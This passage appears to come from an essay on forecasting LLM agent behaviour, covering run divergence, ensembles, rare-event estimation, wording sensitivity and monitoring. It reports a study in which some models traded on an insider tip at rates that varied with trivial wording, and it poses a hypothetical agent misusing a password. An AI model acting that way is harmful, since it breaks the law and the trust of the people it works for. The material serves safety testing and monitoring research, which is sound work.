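Karelin and colleagues argue that noise and chaos act together: rounding creates small differences, and the network's chaotic dynamics amplify them. Jones's continuous loop is a good test of this idea. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice each with 64-bit numbers, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. The two runs moved more than 1% apart in 190 of the chaotic loops, at about the time expected from their exponents, and stayed within 1% for all 1,500 steps in 182 of the periodic loops. When the batches had the same shape, every rerun was identical.

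With the 16-bit format BF16, however, almost all the loops diverged within a step or two, including the periodic ones, so rapid divergence in a model that uses 16-bit arithmetic is not evidence of chaos. In ordinary text, rounding can also change a word when the top candidates are nearly tied, without any earlier exponential growth. Karelin and colleagues' explanation fits the continuous loop well, but for ordinary generation only the part about noise has clear support.

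The distinction between noise and determinism also depends on what an observer can see. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl has argued that some deterministic systems and random processes are observationally equivalent, meaning they produce the same observations with the same probabilities. The logistic map and the fair coin from the introduction are one such pair.

Researchers can distinguish chaos from randomness in an open model by rerunning it exactly. Users of a closed model see only its outputs, which a random process may fit as well as a chaotic one.

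### A weaker description

For ordinary language model agents, the evidence supports sensitivity to small but finite changes, although many such changes have no lasting effect on the result. Such sensitivity doesn't require a positive Lyapunov exponent or an exponential growth rate.

The term "chaos" is well supported for Jones's continuous loop, but it is still an analogy for an agent that writes ordinary text. The case for chaos in such an agent would be much stronger if runs with shared noise diverged at the same rate over a wide range of initial differences. The formula for the predictability horizon also requires a constant rate, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how many steps of an agent's run are predictable.

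## Forecasting what an agent will do over many steps

People can still forecast an agent's behaviour without a predictability horizon, but how well they can do so depends on what they want to predict. This may be the agent's exact path (every token and tool call), whether a particular run will succeed, or only how often such runs succeed.

Forecasting an agent's exact path is nearly impossible. When Bjarnason and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench, repeated runs of two of them at temperature 0 typically diverged within the first 60 tokens. An open model running on deterministic software will reproduce its path, but the rerun takes as long as the original, so it can't show the path in advance.

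Rougher descriptions of an agent's path are more predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs by their mix of action types and by the order of the actions. If one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another reads, searches, edits and tests, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one order into the other takes two changes in a sequence of four, so the order scores 0.5. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports scores for 15 agents, which range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but it seems easier to forecast which kinds of action an agent will take than when it will take them.

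### Ensembles

Meteorologists deal with sensitivity to initial conditions by running a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. They never know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they start a weather model from many slightly different states that all fit the measurements. If 35 of 50 forecasts predict rain on Thursday, the estimated chance of rain is 70%. Forecasts that diverge quickly indicate that the weather is hard to predict from its current state.

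This works better for agents than for weather in one respect, because an agent's context is text that can be copied exactly, and the copies can use the same language model as the original. Meteorologists can't restart the atmosphere, so they have to run a simplified model of it. Copies of an agent can start from identical states and differ only in their noise. If 14 of 20 copies started from step 40 finish the task, the estimated chance of success from that point is 70%. With only 20 copies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

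The environment is harder to copy than the agent. A test program can save and restore the files in a sandbox, but it can't undo an email to a customer, and 20 copies of the agent would send 20 emails. Testers can replace the customer with a simulated one, but then the ensemble forecasts what happens in the simulation, which may differ from what happens with the real customer.

A weather model simulates days of weather in hours, but copies of an agent run no faster than the original, so they finish no earlier than the run they are meant to forecast. Twenty copies also use twenty times the compute. Full ensembles therefore make most sense before deployment or for tasks that recur often.

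### How much the task alone predicts

A forecast for a single run can be scored by its squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the best forecast is p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). This error is 0.21 when p is 70%, 0.25 when p is 50%, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of SWE-bench tasks on average. Someone who knows only this average has to forecast 34.4% for every task, with an expected error of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. If every task really had the same success rate, nobody could do better without information from the run itself. Someone who knows each task's own success rate has an expected error of

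mean of p(1 − p) = mean of p − mean of p² = pass@1 − pass^2

because p² is the chance that two independent runs both succeed. This is the within-task variance.

Bjarnason and colleagues show pass^2 only as a point on a curve, but their results for five attempts are enough to bound the variance. With u = p(1 − p), the chance that five attempts have mixed results is

1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5 = 5u(1 − u)

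This averaged 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview, so the mean of u(1 − u) is 0.0748. Since u can't exceed 0.25, the mean of u must be between 0.081 and 0.100.

| | Error if one knows only the average | Error if one knows each task's success rate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 0.226 | 0.081 to 0.100 | 56% to 64% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 0.232 | 0.058 to 0.072 | 69% to 75% |

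Knowing the task's success rate thus removes more than half of the error. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task, and only information from the run itself can reduce it. However, a forecaster must run a task many times to learn its success rate. For a new task, the forecaster has to guess the rate from similar tasks, and the error will probably fall between the values in the two columns.

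Average scores are much easier to forecast. If runs of different tasks are independent, the variance of a score over 500 tasks is the within-task variance divided by 500. That implies a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points for DeepSWE-preview, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. For Devstral-2, the implied value is 1.1 to 1.2, and they measured 1.1.

They also calculate how many runs of the whole benchmark each of two agents needs before a real difference between them becomes visible:

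n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score and Δ is the true difference. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36.

### Rare behaviour

Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety are rare, and a small ensemble will usually miss them. If a behaviour has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5% when

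n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Probability per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after n runs without an incident. One can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, though the exact limit is lower when n is very small. Claude Fable 5 never went bankrupt in its five runs of E-Commerce Bench, which at the same confidence rules out only bankruptcy rates above 45%.

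Deployment can involve far more runs than any test. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a million runs.

If a rare behaviour develops in stages, a tester can estimate its rate with fewer runs by saving the agent's state at each stage and continuing from there, a method called multilevel splitting. Suppose an agent misuses a password only if it first finds the password, then considers using it, and then goes ahead, and that each stage follows the previous one 10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.1%, so 300 complete runs would have a 74% chance of never showing the behaviour. With splitting, the tester starts 100 runs, saves the ten or so that find the password, and launches 100 continuations from those. The tester then launches another 100 from the continuations that consider using it, and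 multiplies the three success fractions to estimate the overall rate from 300 partial runs. The estimate is rough because it depends on about ten successes at each stage, and it leaves out any route to the behaviour that skips these stages.

### When a small change shifts the probabilities

All of these calculations assume that the probabilities are the same in testing and deployment. A slight change in wording can make that assumption badly wrong. The Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, tested this in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. It used a scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a model trades shares for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management wouldn't like anyone to act on it. The foundation recorded how often the model traded on the tip anyway,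 which would be illegal.

Aithos wrote 36 variations of the scenario. Some changed a name, some the punctuation or formatting, some the sentence structure, and some rewrote the whole text. Aithos ran seven models on each variation 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. The other four models (from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families) sometimes did. For three of these four, the violation rate was 0% with one wording and between 70% and 88% with another. Changing only the company's name raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 43% (Meridian Partners) to 88% (Phoenix Asset Management). With 300 trials, the standard error of each rate is at most about 3 points, so chance can't explain a 45-point gap.

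The headline figures exaggerate the typical effect, because they compare the most extreme of 36 wordings. Some of the changes also weren't purely superficial. One renames the agent from "Alpha" to "Gekko", the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. Aithos didn't publish most of the variations, to keep them out of training data, so readers can't easily check how well they preserve the meaning. The original scenario was already public, and it led to more violations on average than the variations did, possibly because it was in the models' training data. The results also come from one scenario with one main decision, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, the company-name result alone shows that a trivial detail can have a large effect on the probabilities.

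An ensemble of runs with a single wording can't reveal how much the violation rate depends on the wording. Suppose testers choose a wording with a violation rate of 0%. After 300 clean runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A customer then uses a slightly different wording, and the rate is 80%. The testers' estimate was correct for their wording, and more runs with it would only have made them more confident.

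The remedy is to divide the runs among many wordings. With W randomly chosen wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

σ_b² / W + mean of p(1 − p) / (W · n)

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the true rates between wordings. More runs per wording reduce only the second term. Suppose the rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the tester can afford 300 runs.

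| Design | Standard error of the average rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 wording, 300 runs | 25 points |
| 30 wordings, 10 runs each | 5.2 points |
| 300 wordings, 1 run each | 2.8 points |

The last design gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't be used to identify the dangerous wordings, because a single violation could be chance. With ten runs per wording, one with an 80% violation rate would stand out. I expect most safety testers to prefer something like the middle design, since they need to know the worst cases as well as the average.

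Meteorologists face a similar problem. An ensemble with varied starting states accounts for errors in the measurements, but not for errors in the weather model. If the model produces too little rain over mountains, every forecast in the ensemble has that fault, so the forecasts can agree closely and all be wrong. Better measurements don't remove this error, because the model makes it again at every step. Meteorologists therefore combine different models, or vary the parts of a model that they are unsure about.

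An agent's test prompt, simulated tools and simulated users together form a model of deployment. Repeating the test with new random draws does not correct any errors in that model. Varying the prompt, tools and users is the closest equivalent to combining several weather models.

The three models that always refused did so in 10,800 runs each, which puts each model's average violation rate over those 36 wordings below about 0.03%. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of wording.

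### Detecting a shift

To tell a shift in the probabilities from ordinary variation between runs, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, compare runs of the original and the altered prompt, both within each group and between the two:

M = (average similarity of two original runs) + (average similarity of two altered runs) − 2 · (average similarity of an original and an altered run)

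Suppose two runs of the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.8, whichever prompt it is. If an original and an altered run are also 0.8 similar on average, M = 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0, and there is no sign of a shift even though individual runs vary. If they are only 0.6 similar, M = 0.4. (Their separate test for final outputs is less useful, because it tests the hypothesis that all outputs agree perfectly, which a single disagreement refutes.)

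Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, both coding scaffolds. Rewording the instructions usually had a modest effect, while changing the environment could have a much larger one. In one variation of SWE-bench, the agent had to fetch the problem description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 25%. It still used a similar mix of actions (a similarity of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1), but in a different order (0.55).

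Kimi-K2's accuracy on a set of function-calling tasks fell to 0.1% when the required output format changed from JSON to XML, two common ways of writing structured data. The accuracy fell because the model wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets. Testers who know about this failure can forecast it almost perfectly, but a tester who had only used JSON would have had no reason to expect it, however many runs the ensemble contained.

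Rabanser and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording across more models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. The 15 agents' accuracy on the rewritten tasks ranged from 76% to 96% of their accuracy on the originals. These are averages, so the changes on individual tasks may be larger.

### Consistency and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often repeated runs have the same result. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web research and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Their outcome consistency is

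C = mean of (2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − 4 · mean of p̂(1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. This is the within-task variance on a different scale, where 1 means that each task always has the same result and 0 means that every task is a coin flip. DeepSWE-preview would score between 0.60 and 0.67 on SWE-bench.

The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. (An early version of the paper reported much lower scores because an error in the formula gave every task with mixed results a zero.) The scores are somewhat inflated, since a few runs can agree by luck. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. A high score doesn't imply success. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80, mostly because it failed consistently.

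Small test sets make it hard to compare models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.795 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The gap may amount to one task, because three runs per task would give these scores if GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on six.

The type of task seems to matter more. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. This score also covers the agent's paths and costs. τ-bench agents use a fixed set of tools in a simulated world, while GAIA agents search the open web.

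Agents could in principle forecast their own failures. After each run, Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure (AUROC). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The agents had the full record of the run when they gave these ratings, so a forecast made halfway through would be based on less information.

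The ratings were often worse predictions than a constant forecast, which uses an agent's average accuracy for every task. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the mean squared error of the ratings, so higher is better. For an agent with average accuracy a, the constant forecast would score 1 − a(1 − a). Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than this, including GPT-5.5, with 0.82 against 0.79. An agent with an accuracy of 27.9% was so overconfident that it scored 0.46, where the constant forecast would have scored 0.80. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. However, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help predict which runs will fail.

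### Forecasting disagreement from the current state

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, try to forecast at each turn how much two future runs would disagree. Imagine two copies of an agent that continue independently from the same state s, which here means the conversation so far. A language model compares their actions turn by turn. The distance d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Recursive Semantic Divergence is the expected sum of these distances, with later turns counting less:

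U(s) = E[Σ_t γ^t · d(a_t, a′_t)]

Here a_t and a′_t are the two copies' actions t turns from now, and γ is 0.8, so each turn counts 80% as much as the one before. If the copies agree for two turns, contradict each other for two turns and then agree again, the sum is 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 1.15. The largest possible value is 5.

Running many copies at every turn would take a lot of computation, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate U from the text of the conversation. They recorded repeated runs of the same tasks and compared them in pairs. They trained the network to predict, at each turn, the disagreement over the next three turns plus its own discounted estimate of the disagreement after that. The trained network estimates U in a single calculation, without extra runs.

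With γ = 0.8, the next three turns carry about half the total weight and everything beyond the next 20 turns carries about 1%. This makes U a short-range forecast. If two runs of several hundred steps are going to split at step 100, the split will barely affect U at step 50.

U also counts differences that may not matter. If one copy books a hotel and then a flight, and the other books the flight first, both turns count as contradictions. In a check of 695 pairs of calls to different tools, the language model that judged the actions labelled every pair contradictory, although different tools can often produce the same result.

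Abichandani and colleagues used the network's estimates to train small Qwen models, rewarding them for states with low predicted disagreement. The coefficient of variation of the agents' progress (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and rose by 14.2% in the other. The main tests used only eight tasks with eight runs each, and the coefficient also falls when average progress rises, even if the spread stays the same. They don't report how close the network's estimates came to the disagreement in new runs, which would be the direct test of a forecast.

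They measured disagreement directly for a model with 7 billion parameters. After training, disagreement fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a set of general assistant tasks, but didn't improve on airline tasks (0.873 before and 0.875 after). On one airline task, the training made the agent fail more often, and average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. An agent can lower its predicted disagreement by failing in the same way every time.

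### Predicting failure during a run

Restarting runs in pairs would show how early an outcome becomes predictable. A tester saves the state at step k and runs two independent continuations from it. If each succeeds with probability p_k, their outcomes differ with probability 2p_k(1 − p_k). Half the share of differing pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error in predicting success that would remain even for a forecaster who knew everything up to step k.

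If this error is 0.09 at the start, about the same as for DeepSWE-preview, and 8 of 100 pairs of runs continued from the halfway point have different results, the remaining error is 0.04. More than half of the initial uncertainty is then gone by the middle of the run. Repeating this at several steps would give a predictability curve for the outcome without assuming exponential growth. Bigelow and colleagues did something similar for single answers by resampling continuations from each token.

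Monitoring an agent in live use requires signals that take less compute. In Toolathlon, the agent's choice of tools gave little warning until late in a run. Contradictions in the record look more promising, but Wang and colleagues looked for them only in failed runs, so the false alarm rate in successful runs is unknown.

Some failures follow from rules that a monitor can check directly. The two GPT-5.5 runs that went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench must have had a negative bank balance since day 8, because bankruptcy requires ten consecutive mornings with a negative balance. Checking the balance could have raised an alarm more than a week before the end, whatever the agent had done before.

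False alarms make a monitor less useful when the behaviour it looks for is rare. The best AUROC among the 15 agents' confidence ratings was 0.75. If a signal with that AUROC gives scores that follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad runs, a threshold that flags 10% of good runs catches about 37% of bad ones. When a quarter of 1,000 runs are bad, it flags about 93 bad runs and 75 good ones, which may be worth a person's time to review. When only 1% are bad, it flags about 4 bad runs and 99 good ones.

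A small ensemble is practical just before an action that the agent can't undo. The agent program can sample the next action 20 times from the same context without executing any of the samples, so it doesn't need a copy of the environment. If the sampled action is to pay an invoice in 17 cases and to ask for confirmation in three, the program can stop and ask a person. Even if all 20 samples agree, there could still be a 14% chance that another would differ.

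Agreement also doesn't mean the action is right. If the agent misread the amount on the invoice earlier, all 20 samples have that mistake in their context and may pay the wrong sum. Drawing more samples won't expose the mistake, but giving the original invoice to a different model might.
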